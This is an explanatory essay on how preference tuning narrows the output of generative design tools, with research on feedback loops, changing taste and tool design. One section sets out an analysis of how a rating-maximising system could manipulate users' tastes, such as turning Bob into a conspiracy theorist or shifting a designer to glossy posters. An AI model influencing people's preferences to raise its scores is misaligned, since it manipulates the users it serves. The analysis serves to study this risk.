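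To look for a bias towards typical answers, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, where both answers in a pair had equal marks for correctness. The more typical answers still tended to get higher marks for helpfulness, and the team estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But an answer can be clearer or better organised without being more correct, so some of this bias may reflect real quality. HelpSteer also contains general questions and answers, and readers may want more surprise from a poem. The estimates use the average likelihood per token (a word or part of one), while the formula uses the likelihood of the whole text, so a developer can't put these values directly into it.

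Verbalized sampling restores some of the lost diversity without retraining. The user asks, for example, for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The tuned model therefore keeps much of its original range, though users who ask for one answer at a time rarely see it.

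Chatbots from different companies also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 26,000 real questions that have many good answers, and found that each model repeated itself and that different models often gave similar answers. The Decoder reports that the wording was sometimes identical. Sharpening could explain part of this. In the joke example, two models trained on similar text would tell the same joke 52% of the time before tuning and 85% afterwards. However, shared training data could make models similar without any preference tuning, so we can't identify the cause from the resemblance alone.

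*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) qualifies this account by citing research that found supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity while DPO reduced it. After tuning, between 40% and 79% of questions in the TruthfulQA test got answers that all had the same meaning. This is less worrying because TruthfulQA asks mostly factual questions, which a model should answer the same way each time.

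*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that preference tuning reduces diversity but reports that some models' outputs vary more than the human writing they are meant to match. More variety is therefore not always an improvement. Supervised fine-tuning could move diversity towards the human level, whether it started too low or too high.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that tuning makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges. A tool might therefore recognise an unusual story that it would seldom write.

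### Scoring a set of pictures

A developer can also score several pictures together. A simple objective for a set of n pictures is

F = (average score of the pictures) + λ × (average difference between pairs)

where λ sets how much variety is worth. Return to the glossy posters, which score 0.20, and the rough ones, which score 0. Suppose the difference between a glossy poster and a rough one is 1, and the difference between two posters in the same style is 0.

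| Set of four | Average score | Average difference | F when λ = 0.2 | F when λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 glossy | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 glossy, 1 rough | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 2 glossy, 2 rough | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

With λ at 0.2, the best set has one rough poster, and with λ at 0.4 it has two. A rough poster always scores lower on its own, yet including one improves the set. The objective is still scalar because it gives each set one number, but that number is not an average of scores fixed separately for each poster.

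Liu, Li and colleagues use a similar idea in DRIFT. The generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, and each picture earns a bonus for differing from the others in its group. They also add noise to the prompt during training and leave out pictures that lie far from the rest of the batch. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DRIFT raised PickScore to 0.91, compared with 0.74 for ordinary tuning. Visual difference was 0.47, higher than the 0.38 for ordinary tuning but still well below the untuned generator's 0.65. Coverage reached only 0.17.

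The variety bonus can also cause over-optimisation. A badly broken picture differs greatly from the rest and could earn a large bonus, so the team caps the bonus. The team mainly measures quality with the score it trained on, so people still need to judge whether the more varied pictures are better.

The team claims to prove that the bonus leaves the best possible generator unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which bases a picture's total bonus on how much the finished picture differs from the others. Such a bonus would normally change which pictures are worth making, and a developer who wants variety should welcome that.

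Other methods preserve variety without measuring differences between pictures. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a threshold for a good output, then replace the score of every output y above it with

r(z) + β( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) )

where z is one good output that they use as a reference. In the solution to the KL-penalised objective, the original probabilities then cancel, and every output above the threshold becomes equally likely. This is still a scalar score for each output, so a scalar objective doesn't have to produce a narrow generator. They report better quality and more diversity in language models and in models that design molecules, but they did not test image generators.

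*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each output's reward by its current probability, so rare outputs count for more. The generator then produces outputs in proportion to their rewards. If a glossy poster had a reward of 55 and a rough one had 45, the generator would make the glossy one 55% of the time.

Both methods treat outputs as separate items, which may not give a designer the variety she wants. If the generator can make a thousand good glossy posters for every good rough one, and all of them are equally likely, almost all the posters she sees will still be glossy. A set-level objective can correct this, but only if its measure of difference distinguishes glossy styles from rough ones. Otherwise, she may get glossy posters that differ only in details such as the saxophonist's hat.

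## Whether taste stays fixed during iterative feedback

The scores discussed so far rate a poster, or a set of posters, at one moment. But a designer usually works in rounds, reacting to a few posters and getting more until she accepts one. There are two accounts of this process. On the search account, her taste stays fixed, even if she can't describe it, and each choice helps the tool find the poster she likes best. On the formation account, she develops her taste by reacting to the posters, so her later choices may follow standards she didn't have at the start.

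The search account requires only that she would rank the same posters the same way at the start and end of the session, even if she has no particular poster in mind. One set of scores can then guide the whole session. But if her ranking changes, a score fitted to her first few choices may no longer match her taste by the fifth.

### How preferential Bayesian optimisation works

Preferential Bayesian optimisation puts the search account into practice. It repeats four steps:

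1. Model the hidden preference. The algorithm assumes that each setting x of the tool has an unknown score g(x). It usually represents the scores with a Gaussian process, which gives every setting an estimated score and a margin of uncertainty, and assumes that similar settings have similar scores.
2. Choose what to show. The algorithm takes the best setting so far, x⁺, and looks for a rival with a large expected improvement, the average of max(g(x) − g(x⁺), 0). A setting can do well on this measure because its estimated score is high or because the estimate is very uncertain.
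3. Record the user's pick. The model gives option w a probability of exp(g(w)) divided by the sum of exp(g) over all the options shown. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. Update the model. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the scores that made the pick likely, and the next round begins.

This example uses a cruder model than a Gaussian process to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose a brightness slider has five settings, from 0 to 4, and the designer has one favourite. A poster loses a point for every step its brightness is from that favourite. At first, each setting has a 20% chance of being her favourite.

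The tool shows settings 1 and 3, and she picks 3. If her favourite is 3 or 4, setting 3 scores 2 points more than setting 1, so she has an 88% chance of picking it. The chance is 12% if her favourite is 0 or 1, and 50% if it is 2. Multiplying these figures by 20% and rescaling them to total 100% gives the second row of the table.

| Choices so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
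| 3 over 1 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Then 3 over 4 | 6% | 6% | 26% | 45% | 17% |
| Then 3 over 2 | 3% | 3% | 12% | 60% | 22% |

After the first pick, setting 4 has a 35% chance of being one point better than setting 3, so its expected improvement is 0.35. The next highest is setting 2, at 0.30, so the tool shows 4 against 3. When she picks 3 again, the expected improvement falls to 0.17 for setting 4 and rises to 0.38 for setting 2, so the tool shows 2 against 3. Three choices have raised the probability of setting 3 from 20% to 60%.

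The update treats every choice as evidence about the same favourite. Suppose seeing all these bright posters puts the designer off brightness, and her favourite moves from 3 to 1. Expected improvement would rank settings 4 and 2 above 1 in the next round, so the tool would be slow to offer what she now likes. Even if it showed her 1 against 3 twice and she picked 1 both times, the model would give the highest probability, 35%, to setting 2, which has never been her favourite.

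### From sliders to image generators

Real design tools have many sliders that affect one another. *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds* (Koyama, Sato and colleagues, 2017) reduces them to a single slider per round. One end is the best setting so far, and the other is the setting with the largest expected improvement. The user drags the slider to the point she likes best, and the algorithm records that point as preferred to both ends. This gives more information than a choice between two pictures, and in simulations the slider method got closer to the best setting in the same number of rounds.

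The team had crowd workers adjust the colours of photographs using six parameters. Each round took the median of at least five workers' answers, and 15 rounds cost $5.25 per photograph. People then compared six of the results with the originals and with automatic corrections by Photoshop and Lightroom. For each photograph, 23 to 32 of the 33 voters preferred the crowd's version. When the team repeated the process for one photograph from three random starting points, the final colours were similar.

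This is fairly good evidence that colour correction has a stable target, at least for the median of a crowd. But Koyama and colleagues assumed that all workers shared one preference and that any differences were noise. Each worker also did every task twice, with the slider reversed the second time, and the team discarded the two answers if they were more than a quarter of the slider's length apart. This is a sensible check for carelessness, but it would also discard answers from workers who changed their minds.

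*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) replaced the slider with a grid of pictures. The best design so far is at the centre, and the pictures vary along two directions through the space of settings. The user clicks the picture they like best, and the grid zooms in around it. After four clicks, the algorithm builds a new grid. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) uses the same style of gallery.

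Six people tried the gallery on two photographs each, with 12 colour parameters to set. They completed 15 rounds per photograph and pressed a button when they first felt satisfied. They pressed it after 5.36 rounds on average, or about 80 seconds at 14.8 seconds a round, excluding one task in which the participant never pressed it. The study didn't test any other interface, so it shows that people can use the gallery but not that it is faster than ordinary sliders. The gallery beat the single slider in simulations, but the simulated users had fixed preferences by design.

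One participant reported choosing by "criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". Koyama and colleagues count this as a success for the interface, which they wanted to inspire people. But it is also a problem for their algorithm, which assumes that the score function doesn't change. They admit that this assumption doesn't always hold and suggest letting users discard old choices.

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to an image generator. Its system, MultiBO, starts once a user has got as close as she can to the image she has in mind by using prompts. In each round, it shows her four images and she picks one or more that come closest. The algorithm then changes how the generator arranges shapes and textures by bending and stretching some of its internal features.

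In the tests, the user chose a target image in advance and worked through 50 rounds. Thirty volunteers then judged which method's images were closest to the target. MultiBO's win rate was 70.8%. The rate was 31.8% when an automatic similarity measure replaced the user, even though that measure could compare each image directly with the target. Results were worse with ten images per round than with four, which the team attributes to people choosing less reliably among too many options.

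MultiBO is good at finding a known image. The tests don't show how it would work for someone whose goal changes, because the volunteers judged how close the images were to a target the user had chosen before the first round. They also don't show whether the user would have preferred an image from an earlier round.

Rajagopalan and colleagues observed that people with a fixed target still changed their criteria, sometimes judging images by overall meaning and sometimes by the exact position of things. A score fitted to a user's early choices could therefore predict later ones badly, even though the goal stayed the same. The team also found that progress stalled when all four images seemed about equally good or bad.

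### Interactive evolution and Picbreeder

In interactive evolution, a program shows a person a set of images, the person picks the ones they like, and the program combines and mutates the settings behind those images to make the next generation. Koyama and colleagues say that most people use interactive evolution to explore, while their own method is meant to find a single best design.

The best-known example is Picbreeder, a website that Jimmy Secretan, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues launched in 2007. Small neural networks generated the images, and users bred them by choosing favourites from a grid. Users could also publish an image for others to continue breeding. Over many generations, simple blobs became recognisable butterflies, skulls and faces, often through the work of several strangers.

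Stanley's favourite example is a car he bred from another user's image of an alien face. Over successive versions, the eyes moved down until they looked like wheels. He had not set out to make a car, and someone who wanted one would have had no obvious reason to start with an alien.

Brian Woolley and Stanley tested this point in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011). They used images that people had bred on Picbreeder as targets for an automatic version of the same algorithm, which kept the candidates that most resembled the target. The automatic version failed to reproduce the images. A picture's early ancestors often look nothing like it, so selecting for resemblance discards them.

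These results are strong evidence against the idea that creative work always moves towards a target image, but much weaker evidence about whether taste is fixed. Stanley may have liked cars all along and had no way of making one until the alien's eyes moved. A fixed score that rated the alien face highly, and the car higher still, would have led to the same choices. To show that his taste changed, researchers would have had to ask him to compare the same images before and after the session.

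Picbreeder shows that a tool can lose good results by narrowing its search too early. Preferential Bayesian optimisation guards against this by trying settings whose appeal to the user is still uncertain, but it searches only within the space of settings its designers chose, and it usually looks for a single best setting.

### A vision-language model as the selector

Evolving images by picking favorites from each generation takes patience, so developers have tried to automate the picking. In *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, Krol and McCormack worked with a professional artist whose software makes abstract line drawings from 17 continuous parameters. The artist had exhibited and sold work made with it. The study compared two ways of using a pretrained model to rank the drawings.

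For absolute scoring, CLIP-IQA rated each drawing from 0 to 1 by whether it was closer to the phrase "good design" or to "bad design". For head-to-head selection, a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose between two drawings using a prompt that the artist had written. The Glicko system, a rating method for competitive games, then turned the wins and losses into a ranking.

The artist made 1,500 comparisons to rank 100 drawings for the test. The table shows how closely each method matched that ranking.

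| Measure | Absolute scoring | Head-to-head selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the artist | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Drawings shared with the artist's top 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawings shared with the artist's top 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drawings shared with the artist's top 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Time to rank 100 drawings | Under 1 second | About 16 minutes |

Picking ten drawings at random would also match one of the artist's top ten on average. The high correlations probably come from the many messy drawings among the 100, which the artist ranked low and which were easier to rank. Both methods could help the artist clear these away but not choose what to exhibit. Their weakness in ranking the best drawings matters in evolution, where the highest-ranked drawings are the most likely to become parents of the next generation.

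The artist still preferred head-to-head selection. Asking CLIP-IQA for an "insect-like form" produced nothing like an insect, but the vision-language model found some butterfly-like drawings when prompted for them. The artist felt more in control, though more specific prompts didn't always help. A prompt that simply asked for an art critic's judgement worked better than one that named an insect or a bird. After several generations, the model also tended to favour drawings that were too dark and dense, and prompting it to avoid them didn't fully solve the problem.

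Head-to-head selection still used scalar scores in this comparison, since Glicko gives every drawing a rating. Much of the difference in control may come from the longer prompts that the vision-language model accepts. Krol and McCormack tested only one artist and one drawing system, and they say a larger model might do better.

A person breeding images can start by looking for insects and switch to something stranger when it appears. If a model with a fixed prompt replaces that person, it applies the same criterion in every generation unless the artist stops and rewrites the prompt. This makes the process more like search, although the artist can still form new preferences between runs.

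### Evidence that preferences move

Psychologists have found several ways preferences change, though mostly outside creative tools. One is construction, in which people work out a preference when asked for it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. The question seems to affect which features they attend to.

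In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked some participants to explain why they liked or disliked each of several posters, then let everyone choose one to take home. People who had given reasons tended to choose different posters from those who hadn't, and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later. A tool that asks a designer to explain every choice may therefore change what she chooses, possibly for the worse.

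Choosing may also change how much people like the options. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked people to rate household products, choose between two of them, and rate them again. The second time, people tended to rate the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower. But Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this can happen without any change in preference. Suppose someone likes one poster more than another but gives both the same mark because her ratings are slightly noisy. She will probably choose the one she likes more and rate it above the other the second time, even though her preference hasn't changed.

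Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010). Participants believed they were choosing between hidden holiday destinations, but they had no information about the options, so their choices couldn't reveal an existing preference. Their ratings of the destinations they thought they had chosen still rose afterwards, but not when a computer made the choice. Choosing can therefore change how much people like something, though the effect was small and the destinations weren't works of art.

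Repeated exposure can change taste even when people make no choices. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure* (2003), James Cutting reported that showing students obscure Impressionist paintings more often during a lecture course removed their usual preference for famous ones. If familiarity always increased liking, a tool could make almost any style popular by showing it often enough.

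In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Aaron Meskin and colleagues found that the more often students had seen paintings by Thomas Kinkade, the less they liked them. Kinkade was an American artist known for glowing cottages, and critics generally despise his work. The study found no such decline for paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais. The researchers suggest that repeated viewing helps people notice how good or bad a painting is, which fits Hume's remark that showy beauty soon loses its appeal. Another possible explanation is that the students became bored because Kinkade's paintings resemble one another.

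Preferences can therefore move in either direction. But the exposure studies ran over weeks of lectures, while a session with an image tool may last ten minutes. The studies are stronger evidence that a designer's taste could change over a long project than that it changes within a single session.

### A score that depends on the session

A scalar objective is still possible despite these changes, because the score can depend on the session's history. The same Kinkade cottage could score 6 at the first viewing and 4 at the tenth.

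Simple summaries of the history may capture much of the effect. A developer could subtract a small amount for each similar poster the user has already seen, which adds only one number to learn. A tool could also discard old choices, as Koyama and colleagues suggest. If the tool in the slider example discards the designer's first three choices, her two remaining picks of 1 over 3 give settings 0 and 1 a 42% chance each, and setting 2 only 14%. But if her taste hasn't changed, the tool has lost useful evidence.

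A general score of this kind needs far more data. If a user picks one of four posters in each of five rounds, she can make 1,024 different sequences of picks, without counting the different posters she could have seen. Most existing datasets are of little use for this. For example, the samples that Maerten and colleagues give their personal model include nothing about what the user saw earlier.

Feedback also arrives late. Suppose the designer accepts the fifth poster. The dull third poster may have helped by making her want something rougher, or it may have wasted her time. The developer can't tell which from the final acceptance. To find out, the developer would have to show a dull poster at that point in randomly chosen sessions and something else in the rest. If the dull poster raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 55%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,560 sessions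 in each group by the standard formula. The result would apply to only one kind of poster at one point in the session.

### A reason to change the user's taste

If a tool learns how its pictures affect people's taste, and its training rewards satisfaction over a whole session, it may score better by changing what users like. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their main example is a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first conspiracy story at −100, but once it has changed his views, he rates later ones at 100. Over more than two rounds, a system that maximises the sum of his ratings will always show him the stories.

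The same arithmetic applies to posters. Suppose a generator makes glossy posters well and rough ones badly. A user who likes rough posters rates its rough ones at 0.5 and its glossy ones at 0.2. For simplicity, suppose one glossy poster changes her taste, and she then rates glossy posters at 0.9 and rough ones at 0.3. The table gives the total over ten rounds.

| What the tool shows | Rated by her taste at each moment | Rated by her original taste | Rated by her changed taste |
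|---|---|---|---|
| Rough posters only | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Glossy posters only | 8.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |

A tool that maximises a user's rating at each moment will show her glossy posters, even though her original taste would rank them far below rough ones. She is genuinely satisfied at the end, so a survey wouldn't detect a problem. Maximising ratings also puts less pressure on the tool to improve its rough posters, because changing her taste produces higher ratings.

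Maximising the original ratings avoids this result but creates another problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. A tool trained that way would never help someone learn to enjoy difficult music, or let a designer move on from her initial taste. If she had preferred glossy posters from the start, it would keep giving her those.

Adding the user's state of mind to the model doesn't settle which ratings should count, even if the model then predicts every rating in the table perfectly. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single way of behaving is best according to every taste the person could come to have. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

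They also point out that people may judge the same mathematics differently when the example changes. If the user came to love Schoenberg's music after a difficult start, instead of glossy posters, many people would call the influence education. The ratings would look the same in both cases, so a developer needs some other basis for telling education from manipulation.

Looking only one round ahead removes the incentive in this example, because a rough poster earns 0.5 immediately and a glossy one only 0.2. But Carroll and colleagues warn that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people. A tool can also change taste unintentionally by showing people what it makes best.

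This analysis shows what some objectives reward, but it isn't evidence that image tools already behave this way. Most of the tuning methods described earlier reward a single picture or a set of pictures for one prompt, so they don't directly reward preparing the user for the next round. The risk would increase if developers trained tools on whole sessions, and a history-conditioned score would encourage them to do that.

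### Separating search from the formation of taste

An experiment could test the two accounts by having people compare the same posters before and after a session. Researchers would collect about a dozen posters from earlier sessions for the same brief, including some that designers accepted only at the end. New participants would compare pairs of these posters, with some pairs repeated to measure how often people change their answers by chance.

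The researchers would then randomly assign participants to three groups. The first group would use the tool normally. Each person in the second would view the posters from someone else's session without choosing any. The third would spend the same time on an unrelated task. Afterward, everyone would compare the original pairs again.

The search account predicts that people who use the tool, people who only watch, and people who do an unrelated task will all change their answers about equally often. If the unrelated-task group repeated 80% of their choices but tool users repeated only 65%, and most of the extra changes favoured posters that designers had accepted late, that would be good evidence that sessions form taste. Exposure would explain the effect if people who only watched changed as much as tool users, but if they changed less, taking part must have added something.

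The comparisons should use the same pairs each time, because acceptance alone could be misleading. A designer may accept a rough poster in the fifth round that she would have rejected in the first, because she has learned that the tool can't make anything better. Her standard for stopping would have changed, but she might still rank the posters the same way.

Researchers should also repeat the comparisons a week later. If participants' choices have returned to where they started, the session probably had a temporary effect, such as making rough posters look fresh after a run of glossy ones. A score would then have to account for what the designer had seen in the last few minutes. If the new choices last, it would also need an updated record of her taste.

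## What this means for the design of creative tools

Toolmakers have to make design decisions before these experiments are done. When a designer types "poster for a small jazz festival", the tool has to pick the typeface, colour and layout. Its developers have to choose a default look and decide how easily she can change it. They also decide how many posters she sees, how she can respond to them, and whether she or the tool makes the final choice.

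### The default look

Claude Design, which the AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026, turns a written description into a website, slide deck or other visual work. Its results soon became recognisable. Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic* quotes Kyle Chayka of the New Yorker on the cream backgrounds, rusty orange accents, large italic serifs and bars of text like a news channel's ticker. Anthropic describes a "consistent default house style" of warm cream in its developer guidance for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the one Claude Design started with.

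Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* described an earlier default in November 2025. Without guidance, language models almost always produced landing pages with the Inter typeface, purple gradients on white and hardly any animation. Anthropic attributes this to training data, because safe designs dominate the web. OpenAI's *Designing delightful frontends with GPT-5.4* also includes an instruction to avoid purple on white. Two companies correcting the same pattern in separate models makes a shared cause such as web data more plausible. But the web can't have changed enough in a few months to replace purple with cream. Anthropic's later tuning probably contributed to the change, though outsiders can't tell whether that tuning used a learned score.

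Websites were also converging before generative tools existed. *The Default Is Not a Design Decision* (hipuku, 2026) cites a 2021 study that used computer vision to compare sites from 2003 to 2019. Layouts grew more alike after 2007, and the average distance between sites fell by more than 30%. A model that learned from those sites would have a narrow default even if nobody tuned it.

Some designers now avoid the visual style associated with Claude. In *The vibes are off*, Simson reports that Naz Hamid redesigned his personal site without terracotta or serifs so that nobody would think a machine had made it. A few years earlier, visitors would have inferred nothing about how he worked from his choice of colors and typefaces.

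Figma's head of AI research told Fast Company that off-the-shelf models often can't judge design quality reliably, which is partly why the company tunes models on its own designers' picks. It also tunes for variety and to interpret customers' design systems better, meaning the colours, type and components each customer has approved. The most important defaults for a customer with a design system are therefore the customer's own.

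### How strongly the default applies

To fix the purple gradients, Anthropic wrote about 400 tokens of instructions that Claude can load when someone asks for a web page. Anthropic reports that telling Claude to avoid the typefaces Inter and Roboto improved the designs immediately. But Claude then tended to use Space Grotesk, another common typeface. Muzli's *Claude Design, One Week In* describes the same problem with colour. Users who banned cream tended to get a different default, but specific requests, such as pale silver-grey deepening into blue-grey, worked.

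Banning a tool's default choice does little because the next most common choice can take its place. Suppose a tool uses cream 70% of the time, purple 20% and other colors 10%. If it drops cream and keeps the remaining colors in the same proportion to each other, purple's share rises to 67%.

A strength control lets users weaken the default without naming an alternative. Midjourney's "stylize" setting, from 0 to 1,000, controls how strongly the company's own look applies. In Krea 2, users can supply reference images for a style and adjust how much each one counts. This suits designers who recognise a quality but can't describe it, provided they can find a picture that has it. Lee and colleagues say the hard part was separating style from content, because the subject of a reference image often leaked into the new picture.

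Krea released Krea 2 in two versions. According to Krea, Raw is a diverse, malleable base model without the later preference tuning, while Turbo makes high-quality pictures in 8 steps, compared with the 52 Krea suggests for Raw. Users can train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches a model a style, on Raw and run it on Turbo. Krea doesn't recommend making pictures directly with Raw, so most users will be adding their style to a tuned model. Krea says this combination works well. Designers could check by running the same LoRA and prompts on both versions and judging which pictures look more like their own work.

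### How many options to show, and how varied

Four posters in clearly different styles would probably help a designer more than twelve similar ones. In its launch announcement for Claude Design, Anthropic presents the tool as a way to explore more, since even experienced designers rarely have time to prototype a dozen directions. But a dozen cream pages with different headlines are too similar to count as a dozen directions, and the MultiBO tests suggested that people choose less reliably from ten images than from four.

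A tool can lose variety before its image generator runs. Krea 2 has a prompt expander, a language model that rewrites a short request as a detailed caption like those the generator was trained on. Lee and colleagues tuned the expander with rewards for image quality and faithfulness to the request. They warn that an expander trained this way can learn one safe, high-scoring style. It might, for example, rewrite every request for a jazz poster as a description of a moody saxophonist under a spotlight. Even a generator capable of varied images would then draw the same scene each time.

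To prevent this, they added a reward for visual differences between pictures made from the same prompt. They tried lowering its weight during training, but the pictures quickly became less varied once the weight was too small, so they kept the reward active throughout. They give no figures for the effect, but this report from a working product is useful because it suggests that a developer can't add variety early in training and expect it to survive further tuning for quality.

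Developers can also let users decide how much the outputs vary. Midjourney's "chaos" setting makes the pictures in a set differ more from one another. A designer could turn it up at the start of a project and down once she has found a direction.

### Whether users' work becomes more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some had no help, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the gains were largest for writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test. But those stories also resembled one another more, so readers as a group got a narrower range of stories even though each writer had a good reason to accept the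 help.

Vishakh Padmakumar and He He tested the effect of tuning more directly in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024). People wrote argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. As a group, essays written with InstructGPT were less diverse than those written alone, but essays written with GPT-3 were not. This is good evidence that the kind of model matters, not just whether people had help. It doesn't isolate the effect of the learned score, because InstructGPT also had supervised fine-tuning.

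Early suggestions can also narrow one person's ideas, an effect researchers call design fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues showed 60 people an example and asked them to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar. Those who used an image generator copied more from the example than those who worked without help, and they produced fewer and less varied ideas. A designer might therefore do better to sketch before looking at any generated posters.

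Later results have mostly been similar. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT came up with ideas that overlapped more. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues compared Indian and American writers in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), and found that suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. By June 2025 the general press was covering the research, as in Chayka's *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (2025).

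*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025) reports the main contrary result. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people to think of new uses for everyday objects after seeing a mixture of ideas from earlier participants and ChatGPT. When the mixture contained many AI ideas, the group's ideas became more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative, possibly because the AI's suggestions were added to a pool of human ideas instead of replacing it. A poster tool could copy this by showing the designer some human-made posters next to the generated ones.

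Most of these experiments used text, and people working on images may behave differently. The tasks were also short, so they provide little evidence about professionals who spend weeks on a project and have an obvious reason not to produce what everyone else is producing.

### What feedback the user can give

Claude Design accepts more specific feedback than a choice between two posters. Users can comment on a particular element, edit text directly, or adjust spacing, colour and layout with sliders that Claude makes for the design. If a designer drags the lettering into a corner herself, the tool doesn't have to infer that change from a series of rejections. Krea has made a similar move towards direct revision, with Krea 3 able to edit existing pictures and accept up to six reference images (Releasebot, *Krea Release Notes*, 2026).

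An edit that suits this poster, like a new rule in a rubric, may not suit the next one. A tool that keeps a permanent profile of the user should therefore ask her to confirm the edit before adding it to the profile, which takes one extra click.

Midjourney instead collects feedback for personalisation separately from the user's projects. A user chooses between pairs of images, and Midjourney uses the choices to build a profile that steers her later pictures. With version 7, in April 2025, the company turned personalisation on by default for users who had completed this step. They can switch it off or adjust its strength with the stylize setting. But because the pairs are unrelated to the user's current brief, the profile reflects what she likes in general. A designer who loves quiet black-and-white photographs may still want a loud poster for a children's festival.

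### Who makes the final selection

The computer scientist Sam Goree built a phone camera with no shutter button. It took a photograph whenever an aesthetic model gave the view a high score. In *Is There a Human-Centered AI Art?*, Goree calls the result "completely annoying and difficult to use", as he partly intended. People tried to work out why the camera photographed some things and not others. They felt the app was working when they could recognise the model's rule as a kind of taste; otherwise, its choices seemed random.

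Goree thinks researchers test aesthetic models backwards because they treat averaged ratings as the truth and check how often a model matches them. He would rather have people use the models and judge them. He argues that even a model that perfectly predicted what he would feel about a photograph wouldn't be a human-centred technology. Instead, he wants developers to build tools that help people, especially those with artistic training, curate images.

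Goree wants artists to curate the training images as well as pick the best of four posters, because someone reviewing generated pictures can choose only from what the generator makes. Developers who raise the chance of good pictures also lower the chance of unusual ones. A painter, by contrast, makes a long series of small decisions, many of them unconscious, and has enormous freedom in each. Goree imagines a studio whose members collectively own its images, software and hardware, as studios already share kilns and presses.

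He admits that these principles are instincts, not scientific findings. Following them would also take a lot of work. A designer on a deadline won't assemble a training set first, though her studio might do it once and use it for years. Krea's Raw model already makes a small version of this possible. A studio can train the model on its own style instead of building a generator from scratch, though it still inherits the choices Krea made for the base.

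The person using a creative tool doesn't always get control over it. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Adds Brand Controls, Code Sync to Claude Design*, an administrator can approve one standard design system for an organisation and lock it against edits. This keeps the company's material consistent, but its designers may have less freedom than someone using the tool at home.

### The case for a strong default

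Goree also proposes that a generator shouldn't produce commercial-grade images unless the user specifies exactly what they should show. This would preserve the user's artistic choices, but it would make the tool nearly useless to people who don't know how to make those choices. Anthropic offers Claude Design partly to founders, product managers and marketers who have an idea but no design training. Without a competent default, they may produce a bad page or give up on making one.

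Happy Mag's *We spent 24 hours with Claude Design* gives a small example. The magazine asked for a rough website for a psych-rock festival and got a usable one with working buttons in about 40 seconds. Even Fast Company's *What new AI design tools mean for brand typography*, which argues for custom typefaces, accepts that the tools' free fonts give brands "a useful baseline". Doshi and Hauser's results also support this side, since the writers who scored lowest on the creativity test gained the most from the AI's ideas.

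But novices are also the least likely to notice when a default doesn't suit the job. Muzli considers the cream-and-terracotta style beautiful for hospitality and editorial work but wrong for financial products and dashboards. A beginner designing a banking app could easily accept it because it looks professional. The tool's developer could keep the strong default and show one deliberately different option next to it, with a sentence on when each is suitable. The beginner would still have something good to use, and would clearly see that there was a choice.

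### Three ways to use a score

Developers can use the same score to train a generator, to rank its outputs, or to advise the user. The user can overrule the score much more easily in some of these uses than in others. In the earlier example, the generator makes glossy and rough posters equally often and the score slightly favours gloss, but the designer might want a rough poster.

| Use of the score | What happens to the rough posters | How she can overrule it |
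|---|---|---|
| Training the generator | They fall from 50% of the output to about 2% | Change the prompt, add a trained style or switch tools |
| Ranking the outputs | The tool makes them but shows her four glossy ones | Open the rest |
| Advising the user | They appear as often as before, with a lower mark | Ignore the mark |

If she doesn't think to ask for roughness, she would have to look through more than fifty posters from the trained generator, on average, to see a rough one. With ranking, she would only need to click a "show all" button. But she has to know that some posters are hidden, so the button should be easy to find and show how many there are.

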